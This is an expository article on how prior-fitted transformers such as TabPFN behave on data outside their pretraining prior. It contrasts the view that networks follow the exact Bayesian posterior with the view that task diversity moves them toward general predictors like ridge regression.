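# How prior-fitted transformers behave on tasks outside their pretraining distribution

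## Prior-fitted networks and what lies outside their prior

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a neural network that takes a whole dataset as input and returns predictions for new cases. Its developers train it once, on a very large number of small artificial datasets, and its parameters then stay fixed, whereas most machine-learning methods fit a model's parameters to each new dataset. When a user supplies a real dataset and the cases to predict, the PFN makes its predictions in a single pass through the network. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, using a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The best-known later example is TabPFN, a family of PFNs for spreadsheet-style tables.

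Developers write the program that generates the artificial datasets, and they build into it their assumptions about what real data look like. As long as those assumptions hold, there is a precise theory of what a well-trained PFN should output. Its behavior on data that violate them is much less well understood, which matters to anyone who relies on its predictions or their probabilities.

### The pretraining loop

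A task is one rule for generating data. In linear regression, for example, a task is a particular list of coefficients, and each label is the sum of the features multiplied by their coefficients, plus random noise. The prior is a probability distribution over tasks, and the developers' program samples from it.

In each round of pretraining, the program draws a task from the prior and generates a dataset from it, say a hundred rows of features with their labels. It then hides the label of one row (in practice, of several). The network receives the other rows, called the context, and the features of the row whose label is hidden, called the query. It outputs a probability for each possible label. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An optimizer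 adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, the program discards the dataset, and the next round begins with a new task.

Because the task keeps changing, the network can't lower its loss by memorizing labels. It has to use the context to narrow down which rule produced the data. Learning a task from the context alone, with the weights unchanged, is usually called in-context learning. When the label is a number, Müller and colleagues divide its range into buckets that are equally probable under the prior, and the network assigns a probability to each bucket.

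### The forecast that the loss rewards

Suppose the prior contains just two tasks, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and the program picks each half the time. The context is three tosses, all heads. The biased coin produces this context with probability 0.729, and the fair coin with probability 0.125. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these probabilities by the task's prior probability, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives a weight of 0.85 to the biased coin and 0.15 to the fair one. The best forecast for the next toss averages the two coins' forecasts with these weights, so the probability of heads is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84.

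The weights are the posterior, and the averaged forecast is the posterior predictive distribution. In general, with $t$ for the task, $D$ for the context, $x$ for the query's features and $y$ for its label,

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt, \qquad p(t \mid D) \propto p(D \mid t)\, p(t).$$

For most priors of practical interest nobody can compute this integral exactly. The traditional methods approximate it separately for every new dataset, often slowly. A PFN skips the integral altogether. It arrives at the same forecast because the log loss has its minimum there, which takes three lines to show. Write $q_\theta$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and average the loss over everything the program can generate:

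$$
\begin{aligned}
\ell(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{D,x,y}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Big[-\sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\,\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\log\frac{p(y\mid x,D)}{q_\theta(y\mid x,D)}\Big] + C.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line groups the generated datasets that share a context and a query. Within each group, the hidden label follows the posterior predictive distribution by construction. For example, 84% of the runs that begin with three heads continue with a fourth. The third line adds and subtracts $\log p(y \mid x, D)$. The term $C$ is the average randomness of the labels, which does not depend on the network's weights. The other term is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Lowering the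 log loss on generated datasets therefore moves the network's output toward the posterior predictive distribution, although training never evaluates that distribution.

The average in the last line is taken over the contexts and queries that the prior generates, weighted by how often each occurs. Müller and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network at the exact minimum matches the posterior predictive distribution wherever the prior gives the context and query a positive density. Where the density is zero, the loss does not constrain the network's predictions. A kind of context that occurs once in a billion datasets has a weight of one billionth in the average.

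Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) refine the formula in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. The query's features can be evidence about the task if the tasks that tend to produce such features also tend to attach certain labels to them. The network is then trained toward a forecast that weights each task by $p(t \mid D, x)$ instead of $p(t \mid D)$. The two versions agree when the prior draws the feature distribution and the labeling rule independently, but the priors behind TabPFN and its main rivals do not draw them independently. Kobialka and colleagues trained a network on a small artificial prior for which they could compute both versions exactly, and the network's outputs followed the version that uses the query. The difference between the versions shrinks as the context grows and the posterior settles on one task.

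### How close trained networks come

The proof applies to a perfect minimum of the loss, which real training does not reach. Müller and colleagues first tested the size of this gap with Gaussian processes, a class of priors over smooth curves whose posterior predictive distribution has a closed form. On a plot, the network's mean and 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. In a larger comparison, on datasets of up to 2,000 examples with several features, the network's log loss came very close to that of the exact posterior, and it got closer as the network trained on more datasets.

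Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, returned to the same class of priors and asked what the remaining error depends on. The error fell as they added layers (from 2 to 32) and made the buckets finer (from 16 to 256). They also proved that, with suitable weights, the layers of a simplified transformer can carry out the steps of an iterative calculation of the posterior mean and variance. They leave open whether ordinary pretraining finds such weights.

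Both results concern smooth curves and a closed formula, which are far from the priors used in practice. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) built a harder test. They generated realistic table features from the prior of TabICL, another PFN for tables, and used a small neural network with random weights to produce the labels. They approximated the exact posterior with a large Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation, a slow method that samples tasks in proportion to their posterior weight. The simulation predicted only slightly better than the PFN. The gap showed mainly at context sizes that were uncommon in pretraining, and a small share of inputs accounted for most of it.

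Hülskamp and colleagues trained several small networks that differed only in random seed and training data, and counted how often two of them predicted different classes on real tables. For one architecture, the rate fell quickly up to about 10,000 pretraining datasets, then slowly from 9.1% to 7.6% with more data. Synthetic test data showed the same pattern. A sixfold increase in the number of parameters brought only a modest further reduction. Hülskamp and colleagues consider it plausible, but have not proven, that the networks disagree on inputs that are rare under the prior, because these contribute so little to the loss that more training barely changes the predictions for them.

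This kind of accuracy is always relative to one particular prior. *Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection* (2026) measures how much error a change of prior introduces. The network in that study estimates the probability that each column of a table has any influence on the outcome. On 300 datasets from a simple linear prior that it had not trained on, its probabilities differed from the exact ones by 0.19 on average and were mostly too low. After two hours of further training on the linear prior, the average error was 0.03. The original error arose mainly, if not entirely, because the network's estimates reflected the prior it had first trained on.

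Some errors occur well inside the prior and have nothing to do with rarity. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report one in the original PFN architecture in *Position*. They trained a network on coins of varying bias and gave it contexts containing only heads. The correct forecast depends on how many heads there are, and the network could not count them. A transformer's attention layers form weighted averages over the context, and the average of identical items is the same whether there are three or thirty. The second version of TabPFN gets around this by adding random noise features to the input.

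### TabPFN and its prior

A PFN for real tables needs a prior broad enough to generate datasets resembling both hospital registers and lists of loans. The original TabPFN, published in 2023, combined two kinds of generator in equal parts, as Kobialka and colleagues describe. One is a structural causal model, a random graph in which each node's value is a randomly chosen function of the nodes that feed into it, plus noise. For every row, the program passes fresh noise through the graph, then takes some of the nodes as features and one as the label. The other is a Bayesian neural network, here meaning a network with randomly drawn weights. The program feeds it random features and takes the outputs as labels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TabClustPFN* that TabPFN was pretrained on about 130 million synthetic datasets.

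The first version of TabPFN handled tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 numerical features, and the second raised the limit to 10,000 rows. Later versions are deeper and train on more elaborate priors. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on the May 2026 version, describes training on more than 8 trillion tokens (units of input), with a prior of causal models that now includes spatial and time-dependent structure. The newest version, TabPFN-3.5, followed in September with its own technical report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

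TabPFN's developers report in *TabPFN-3* that they trained that version and its predecessors on synthetic data. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, instead classify the second through third versions as pretrained on real tables, but the developers' own account deserves more weight on this point.

The prior of TabPFN-3 also contains tasks in which the query differs systematically from the context, so the network has to extrapolate. Queries beyond the range of the context are therefore common for this version, but they may be rare for a version trained without such tasks. Which tasks fall outside the prior depends on the model and can change from one release to the next. So a shift between the context rows and query rows of a single table, which Loza and colleagues tested, is not the same as a table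 that the prior would not produce.

### PFNs and the transformers of the regression experiments

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes from small GPT-style transformers trained on linear regression. These networks receive the examples as a sequence, with each example's features followed by its label. A causal mask lets each position draw only on earlier positions, and positional encodings mark the order. The network predicts every label from the pairs that precede it. It usually outputs a single number and is trained with a squared-error loss.

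The PFN of Müller and colleagues combines the features and label of each context example into one token and uses no positional encodings, so the order of the examples does not affect the output. Context examples attend to one another, while each query attends to the context but not to other queries. For each query, the model outputs a distribution over labels.

Results on one kind of network still bear on the other because both train on datasets sampled from a chosen distribution over tasks, and in both a Bayesian answer minimizes the loss. For squared error, that answer is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, which follows from grouping datasets as in the derivation above. Linear regression is useful because researchers can write down this mean and compare the network's output with it on any input. Hülskamp and colleagues cite such experiments when they allow that a PFN might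 generalize beyond its prior.

These experimental results only partly transfer to PFNs. A network that predicts a single number provides no direct evidence about the uncertainty a PFN outputs, and order effects in a GPT-type model may not occur in a PFN. The experiments also often reuse a fixed set of M pretraining tasks, whereas TabPFN's program draws a new task for each dataset.

### Four cases

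The phrase "outside the prior" can describe four situations with different consequences. A prior over straight lines through the origin, $y = wx$ plus noise, with slopes $w$ between −1 and 1, can illustrate them.

| Case | Example | Does the prior contain the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset of very low density | A line of slope 0.5 on which the noise happens to be extreme in every row | Yes |
| Unseen task from the same family | Pretraining reused 1,000 slopes drawn from the range; the new slope is another draw from that range | Only if the prior means the whole range |
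| Task from an excluded region | A line of slope 3 | No |
| Different kind of function | A sine wave | No |

The correct prediction on an unseen task is ambiguous only when M is finite. If the program draws a fresh slope for every dataset, a new slope between −1 and 1 comes from the same distribution as the training slopes. If it reuses 1,000 slopes, the prior could be either those slopes or the range they came from, and each prior has its own posterior. The experiments on task diversity test which posterior a trained network approaches.

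A line with a slope of 3 and a sine wave both lie outside the prior. A network that had learned a general procedure for fitting lines would predict the steep line well, even though it had never trained on such a slope. On the sine wave, the same procedure would return the best-fitting line, which describes the data poorly no matter how accurately the network computes it. Success on the steep line is therefore no evidence of success on the sine wave.

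A network receives only the dataset, not the task that generated it, so the cases are hard to tell apart in practice. In the two-coin example, a context of a hundred tosses with twenty heads could come from a fair coin in an extraordinary run of luck, but a coin that lands heads one time in five, which the prior lacks, would produce it routinely. The input is identical either way, so the output must be too. Because every particular sequence of a hundred tosses is improbable, the relevant measure is how often pretraining yields anything like this one. The two-coin program yields twenty heads or fewer about once in 3.6 billion datasets, so a pretraining run the size of TabPFN's would most likely not contain a single example.

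### Two senses of support

The support of a prior is the set of things to which it gives a non-zero probability or density. A prior over tasks also induces a distribution over datasets, so "support" can refer to either of two sets. Support over tasks is the set of rules the program can draw, while support over datasets is the set of tables it can generate, which can be much larger.

Gaussian noise is the usual reason. If the noise on each label follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the density of a dataset (given its features) under the prior over slopes is

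$$p(D) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(y_i;\, w x_i,\, \sigma^2)\; p(w)\, dw.$$

A bell curve never reaches zero, so every term in the product is positive, and so is the integral, whatever the labels are. Data from the line of slope 3 and from the sine wave therefore have positive density, and the posterior predictive distribution exists for them even though no task in the prior matches the process that generated them. Statisticians call this mismatch misspecification.

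Suppose twenty rows come from a line of slope 3, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and the feature drawn from a standard normal distribution. The nearest slope in the prior is 1. The data are typically less probable under that slope than under the true one by a factor of about $10^{69}$, but they are even less probable under every other slope in the prior's range. The posterior therefore concentrates at the edge of that range, with a mean slope of about 0.99. For a query at $x = 1$, the exact Bayesian forecast is a normal distribution centered near 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Its interval is narrow but in the wrong place, because the true labels center on 3.

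If the prior instead has no noise, so that every label lies exactly on a line with slope between −1 and 1, data from a steeper line have zero density under it. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so there is no exact forecast to compare with a network's.

Papers differ on this. The theorem of Müller and colleagues depends on the prior's support over datasets. Hülskamp and colleagues divide deployment tasks into those the prior can express and those it cannot, and they write that no posterior predictive distribution exists for the second group. They include in that group contexts of a size that never occurred in pretraining, even when the task itself is ordinary. The claim that no such distribution exists is too strong for tasks with Gaussian noise. The formula still returns a forecast for the line of slope 3, but that forecast is no longer guaranteed to be the best one for data of that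 kind.

The exact posterior's prediction on such a dataset can thus be calculated, but the training loss does not determine what the trained network predicts there. Pretraining is so unlikely to produce twenty rows resembling a line of slope 3 that no run will ever contain them. Suppose two networks behave identically on everything that pretraining generates, but on this dataset one outputs 1 at the query, in agreement with the posterior, and the other outputs 3, in agreement with the data. Their training losses are the same to any measurable precision. Which network training produces depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the rest of the training data, and researchers can find out only by testing. Hülskamp and colleagues compared networks trained independently on the same prior and found that they disagreed more on datasets outside its support.

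## The view that the network follows the posterior of its prior

The exact posterior may be the best predictor of a network's output even on data that pretraining never produces, where the training loss does not constrain that output. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) makes the most direct case for this view. The posterior predictive distribution is an average over tasks, and an average of curves can have a shape that none of the curves has. When it does, a network that approximates the average well will produce a shape that its training data never contained. The exact posterior predicts this behavior, although it looks like generalization beyond the prior to someone who knows only the training functions.

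Testing this requires priors whose posterior can be computed exactly. Müller and colleagues built theirs from large but finite sets of functions, which turns the integral over tasks into a sum. Features lie between 0 and 1, and each label is the function's value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. They trained small networks with the original PFN architecture on contexts of 1 to 100 examples and kept the settings that reached the lowest training loss. Then they compared the mean of each network's forecast with the exact posterior predictive mean.

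### Shapes that no single task has

The simplest of these priors contains only step functions with a single upward jump, which vary in starting height and in the position and size of the jump. The network trained on this prior still predicted smooth curves, and an example shows why. Suppose the context has labels near 0 for every feature below 0.4, labels near 1 for every feature above 0.6, and no examples in between. A jump anywhere in the gap fits these data equally well. A quarter of the possible jump positions are below 0.45, so the average prediction at that query is 0.25. At 0.5 it is 0.5. The posterior mean therefore rises linearly across the gap, even though every function in the prior is a step.

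However, only the mean is smooth. At the query of 0.5, the exact forecast has two narrow humps, one near 0 and one near 1. It gives almost no probability to a label of 0.5, which is five noise standard deviations from either, yet the label would fall there if the true function were a ramp. So a network that reproduces the posterior can be right about the mean but badly wrong about the distribution, and its probabilities can then be poorly calibrated. Müller and colleagues report only means for these experiments.

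In another experiment, the prior contains waves of a single frequency, $0.2\sin(3\pi x + \varphi)$, with the phase $\varphi$ left to vary. The test data come from a slower wave, $\sin(2\pi x)$, and the network answered with a nearly flat line, as did the exact posterior. Averaging waves of one frequency gives another wave of the same frequency:

$$\sum_{\varphi} p(\varphi \mid D)\; 0.2\sin(3\pi x+\varphi) \;=\; 0.2\,R\,\sin(3\pi x+\bar\varphi), \qquad 0 \le R \le 1.$$

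The factor $R$ is 1 when a single phase holds all the weight and 0 when the weight is spread evenly. No choice of weights can produce the slower wave. While the context leaves many phases plausible, they cancel out and the forecast is a flat line. But between 0 and 1, some phases overlap with the slower wave better than others do, so a large enough context will single one out, and the exact forecast then becomes a wave of the wrong frequency.

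In one of the three experiments, half the functions in the prior are these waves and half are straight lines of various heights and slopes. Given points from a slightly sloping wave, the network predicted a sloping wave, although neither half of the prior contains one. The exact posterior did the same, because when the context leaves both a wave and a line plausible, their weighted average is a sloping wave. Müller and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to Yadlowsky and colleagues, who had found no such ability in transformers. Müller and colleagues also found that longer training brought the network's prediction closer to the exact one, with diminishing returns. This supports their account, because it suggests that part of the mismatch comes from unfinished training.

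### Reweighting tasks and shifting them

In all three experiments the tasks form a fixed list, and the context can only change their weights. Other priors give the exact posterior more room to move. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, worked out a case in which linear-regression tasks come in clusters. The coefficients in each cluster follow a bell curve around the cluster's center, so the prior is a mixture of Gaussians. The posterior is then a mixture of the same number of Gaussians, with new weights and new centers. With a single feature, and leaving aside differences in the feature distribution, the center $w_j$ moves to

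$$\tilde w_j = \frac{w_j + \delta \sum_i x_i y_i}{1 + \delta \sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the spread of slopes within a cluster and $\sigma_y$ is the label noise. The exact mean forecast multiplies the query by the weighted average of the new centers.

The clusters' weights change much faster than their centers. Suppose the clusters are centered on slopes of −1 and 1, with $\sigma_w = 0.25$ and $\sigma_y = 1$, and the data come from a line of slope 3. A single example at $x = 1$ with label 3 moves the odds from even to about 280 to 1 in favor of the upper cluster, but moves that cluster's center only from 1 to 1.12. The center reaches 2 after 16 such examples and 2.5 after 48. Lin and Lee call the early phase, in which reweighting dominates, task retrieval, and the later phase task learning.

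This example complicates the use of steep lines as a test. When the prior allowed only slopes between −1 and 1, the exact posterior stayed near 1 no matter how many points from a line of slope 3 it was conditioned on. With the bell-curve prior, it approaches 3 because every slope has some density. A network that predicts a steep line well may therefore be following its posterior. An experimenter has to check the tails of the prior before counting the result against the posterior account.

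Lin and Lee also let each cluster have its own feature distribution, and then the error of the exact posterior's predictions can rise before it falls. In one of their settings, the features resemble those of a cluster with slope −1, while the labels follow a slope of +1. With their parameters, each example's features favor the wrong cluster by about 2 nats on average (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), and its label favors the right cluster by only about 1. The wrong cluster gains weight and the error rises. The slow shift of the centers brings it down again only after dozens of examples. So a rise in a network's error with more context doesn't by itself show a failure of Bayesian prediction, because the error of the exact calculation can rise too.

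Lin and Lee trained ten-layer GPT-2-style transformers on such priors to test whether networks follow the formula. The networks approximated the exact predictor in every setting tested, but less closely as the number of clusters rose from 4 to 20 or the number of features from 2 to 32.

### Agreement in numbers

Results on other families of tasks also support the account. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) compared transformers with the exact Bayesian predictor on linear and nonlinear problems, including mixtures of function classes. The transformers' errors matched the predictor's, and so did the coefficients implied by their predictions. Where no exact formula was available, Panwar et al. used Monte Carlo sampling or strong existing methods as the reference.

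Agreement on tasks from the prior is a weak test, though, because any network with a low loss must pass it. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested whether a transformer also agrees with the exact predictor where that predictor is wrong. They trained it on sequences of 64 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of values that evolved independently, each depending only on its own previous value. They then shuffled which symbol stood for which pair, so that the two values, read by the original assignment, no longer evolved independently. The exact predictor can't represent this dependence, so its forecasts stay worse than those of a predictor that knows the true source, however long the sequence runs. Feder and Urbanke calculated from the prior alone that this penalty would be 2.237 bits per symbol in the long run. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's penalty was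 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

The transformer agreed impressively well with the exact predictor on a large error. A general method for learning transitions would eventually eliminate this error, and the transformer showed no sign of doing so. However, 1,024 symbols provide only about 16 observations for each of the 64 rows in the transition table, so such a method would have had little data to learn from. The agreement was also weaker early in the sequence. After 32 symbols, a two-layer network was 0.209 bits from the exact predictor, and a four-layer network was 0.062 bits from it.

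In a further test, the rules of the source changed after 256 symbols. The exact predictor does not model such changes, so it keeps using the old data as if they still applied. The transformer's loss jumped about as much as the exact predictor's and fell again at about the same pace. Feder and Urbanke restrict the account to pretraining that draws a fresh task for every sequence. When pretraining reuses M tasks, it isn't obvious whether to compare the transformer with the posterior behind the memorizing predictor (dMMSE in linear regression) or the one behind the generalizing predictor (ridge regression).

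They also warn that equal losses do not prove that a network computes a posterior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) give an example relevant to the means in the step and sine experiments in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*. After the same observation, two priors over a pair of regression coefficients lead to the same mean prediction at a query. One predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two, but a plot of means can't show this difference.

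Their remedy is to let the network continue the data itself. The network predicts the next coin toss, they sample a result from that prediction and append it to the data, and they repeat this many times. The share of heads in the completed run is one draw from the distribution over coin biases implied by the network's predictions. For a transformer trained on coins of every bias, many such runs closely reproduced both the prior and the exact posterior after 32 tosses. Müller and colleagues ran a related check on a PFN in their 2025 position paper. On average, a true posterior forecast should not become more certain when its own samples are added to the data. The PFN's standard deviations shrank slightly over the first few steps and then held steady, so the network was close to Bayesian in this respect, but not exactly Bayesian.

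### When the exact posterior is wrong

If a network does follow its posterior, it also inherits the posterior's errors, and these can grow with more data. Müller and colleagues demonstrate this with a calculation that involves no network. The prior contains two equally likely coins, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.6, and the real coin is fair. Each head is evidence for the 0.6 coin and each tail is evidence for the 0.3 coin, but heads count for slightly more. Over fair tosses, the average evidence per toss is

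$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.067 \text{ nats}$$

in favor of the 0.6 coin. The evidence adds up over tosses, so the odds grow exponentially. The following figures apply to contexts in which exactly half the tosses are heads.

| Tosses | Odds for the 0.6 coin | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.54 |
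| 40 | 14 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 100 | about 800 to 1 | 0.60 |

The forecast reaches the right answer at about ten tosses and then moves away from it. By 100 tosses it is further from the truth than it was before the first toss, and the posterior puts almost all its weight on the 0.6 coin, although the true coin is fair. But about one in seven runs of 100 fair tosses contains 44 heads or fewer, which tips the evidence toward the 0.3 coin and makes the forecast even worse. As the context grows, such exceptions disappear, and the weight settles on the task with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. That divergence is 0.020 nats per toss for the 0.6 coin and 0.087 for the 0.3 coin, which gives the difference of 0.067 above.

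A blend of the prior's two coins, with two-thirds of the weight on the 0.6 coin and one-third on the 0.3 coin, would give the perfect forecast of 0.5. The posterior does not keep those weights, because it is computed as if one coin produced every toss. Bayes' rule updates each coin's weight by how well that coin alone predicts the whole context, so the accuracy of the blend has no effect.

The same thing happens with curves. Müller and colleagues added downward jumps to the step prior and tested it on data that rise and then fall again. Suppose the true function is 1 on the middle third of the range and 0.5 on either side. This is exactly the average of two steps, one rising from 0 to 1 at the first boundary and the other falling from 1 to 0 at the second. But each step alone misses every label in the outer thirds by 0.5, or five noise standard deviations. A smaller step, from 0.5 to 0.75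 at the first boundary, misses by only 0.25 in two of the thirds. With 12 evenly spaced examples, it is typically more than $10^{32}$ times as probable as either large step.

The posterior weight therefore goes to small steps, some rising and some falling. If the two kinds tie, the forecast is a slight bump, 0.625 at the sides and 0.75 in the middle. More often, noise in the labels breaks the tie, and the forecast is a single step. Additional data can't help, because each new point lowers the weight on the two large steps that together would have fitted the function. Müller and colleagues found that the exact forecast was much flatter than the data and that the trained network's forecast was similar.

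Very flexible priors can have the same problem. In the same paper, a Gaussian process over smooth curves receives between 10 and 400 points from a step function. Its 95% interval mostly covers the jump when there are few points, but narrows around a curve that is too smooth when there are many.

### Where networks leave the posterior

Müller and colleagues acknowledge limits to their account. Some come from the architecture, such as the original PFN's inability to count identical inputs. Aswadi and colleagues used a transformer that reads coin tosses in order, and it tracked the exact posterior, so this failure is specific to one design and is only weak evidence against the account as a whole.

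Another limit concerns inputs for which the training data don't determine the answer. To illustrate this, Müller and colleagues trained 100 small feed-forward networks that differed only in random seed. The networks were not transformers and did no in-context learning. Their only training inputs were 0 and 1, which belonged to different classes. All 100 networks classified both inputs correctly, but their predictions between 0 and 1 varied widely. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made their predictions much more similar across the whole interval.

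The noise gives every input between 0 and 1 positive density, so each has a correct probability. But an input has to stray by five standard deviations to reach the midpoint, which happens in fewer than one example in three million, so the networks' agreement in the middle must come largely from what they learned on either side. Müller and colleagues recommend widening the training data in this way instead of relying on extrapolation. They add that the architecture can also widen the effective support, since a network whose output doesn't change when its inputs are shifted will handle shifted data predictably.

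The fallback to nearest neighbors is harder for this view to explain, because it occurs where the exact posterior exists. Using the prior with upward and downward steps, Müller and colleagues gradually moved the parts of a test dataset further apart, making the dataset less likely. The network stayed close to the exact forecast while the likelihood was high. As the likelihood fell, the network's predictions became more like those of a nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each query the label of the closest context example. Gaussian noise keeps the density of all these datasets above zero, so a perfectly trained network would have matched the posterior on every one.

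On the sloping waves, the network departs from the exact posterior and predicts better as a result. As the context grows, the posterior gets worse and converges on a wrong solution, as in the coin example, while the network continues to predict a sloping wave. The network had trained on contexts of up to 100 examples, and Müller and colleagues rule out unfamiliar context length as the cause and classify the departure as an approximation error. Their eight best networks also shared a smaller error on this prior. As the slope grew, all of them predicted a taller wave than the exact posterior did, which Müller and colleagues suspect is due to a bias in the architecture.

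The experiment that seems to be the best evidence for this account therefore supports it only for small contexts. For larger contexts, the posterior no longer explains why the network gets the shape right, so the explanation must lie in the architecture or the training. Müller and colleagues concede the general point in their position paper, writing that exact Bayesian inference converges on a nearby but wrong task, whereas neural networks have gracefully handled distributions close to those they trained on. They leave open when a PFN will do one or the other.

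## The view that task diversity takes the network away from that posterior

When pretraining reuses a fixed list of M tasks, the exact posterior gives weight only to those tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers follow this posterior only while M is small. With tens of thousands of tasks, the networks predicted new tasks about as well as any method could, even though copying the posterior would have given a lower training loss. This result led to the view that task diversity, here the number of distinct tasks, takes a network away from the posterior over its training tasks.

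### Two predictors for one training set

The tasks are linear regressions with eight features, so each task is a vector $w$ of eight coefficients. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept this list fixed. For each training sequence, they picked one vector from the list at random and used it to generate 16 examples with fresh features and fresh label noise of variance 0.25. The network, an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer, was trained with squared error to predict each label from the examples before it.

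A standard run lasted 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences. Each task therefore appeared in two million sequences when there were 64 tasks, and in about 3,900 when there were 32,768.

Squared error has its minimum at the posterior mean, so the best possible predictor for this training set has an exact formula. It is the memorizing predictor, dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), and it averages the M vectors:

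$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_l^\top x_j)^2\big)}\; w_i$$

The sums over $j$ include every example in the context, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This is Bayes' rule with equal prior weights, and a vector's posterior weight falls exponentially with its squared error on the context. The prediction for a query $x$ is $\hat w^\top x$.

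The list is itself a sample from a wider distribution, the standard normal. For tasks from that distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Each row of $X$ contains the features of one context example, and $y$ contains the labels. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and the penalty matters less as the number of examples grows.

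dMMSE and ridge regression can estimate very different slopes. Suppose there is one feature, two training tasks with slopes 1 and −1, and a context of four examples, all at $x = 1$ with label 0.4. The squared errors add up to 1.44 for slope 1 and 7.84 for slope −1. Dividing the difference by $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$ gives 12.8, so the odds in favor of slope 1 are $e^{12.8}$, or about 360,000 to 1. The dMMSE estimate is 1.0000 to four decimal places, while ridge regression gives $1.6 / (4 + 0.25)$, or about 0.38. More such examples would leave dMMSE at 1 and bring ridge regression closer to 0.4.

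Either answer can be right, depending on how the slopes are distributed. If the only possible slopes are 1 and −1, the labels must come from slope 1 with unlikely noise. If slopes follow a bell curve, a slope near 0.4 is much more plausible.

### From one predictor to the other

Raventós and colleagues tested each network on fresh sequences from its M training tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the standard normal distribution. With up to about $2^6$ (64) training tasks, the network's error on those tasks was almost as low as dMMSE's, which is the lowest possible. On new tasks it did much worse than ridge regression. In this range, the posterior account from the previous section holds, with the M tasks as the prior.

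Above about $2^6$ tasks, the network's error moved away from that of dMMSE and toward that of ridge regression on both kinds of test. The network began to predict new tasks much better than dMMSE and training tasks somewhat worse. The change was gradual at this training budget, and it could have happened only because more tasks mean fewer sequences for each, leaving the network too little data to learn the list. If so, more data per task should bring the network closer to dMMSE at every M.

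Raventós and colleagues next doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences in each training step while keeping the list of tasks the same. Up to about $2^{14}$ tasks, the explanation held, and more data made the network less like ridge regression. Between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the effect reversed. Beyond that point, which they call the task diversity threshold, more data on the same list brought the network's predictions closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Three combinations of batch size and training length that gave each task the same number of sequences also produced networks with the same behavior, so the behavior depends on the amount of data per task, regardless of how it is supplied.

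They extrapolate from runs of finite length that the gradual change from one predictor to the other would become a sharp jump if each task had unlimited data.

Even at the threshold, the training vectors are far too sparse for the two predictors to coincide. In eight dimensions, a typical task vector has a length of about 2.8, and by a rough calculation the nearest of 32,768 training vectors is about 0.9 away from a new one. A predictor that identified this nearest vector perfectly would still add a squared error of about 0.8 to the label noise of 0.25, while ridge regression with 15 examples adds only about 0.3.

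The same numbers show how much accuracy the network gives up on its training tasks. By the last label of a sequence, the 15 earlier examples usually contain enough information to single out one vector from a list of 32,768. At that position dMMSE would have an error close to 0.25, which is the noise alone, whereas ridge regression has about 0.55. Early in the sequence dMMSE has no such advantage, because the context can't yet identify the task. Memorizing the training tasks would therefore lower the training loss only at the later positions, but the networks beyond the threshold did not memorize them even so.

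### Short training and blurred memory

A network that behaves like ridge regression might still reach dMMSE with more training. To test this, Raventós and colleagues used a smaller, four-layer transformer, which needed little enough compute to train for two million steps. Its threshold was lower, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and stayed in that range even when the network trained on eight times as much data as in the shortest runs.

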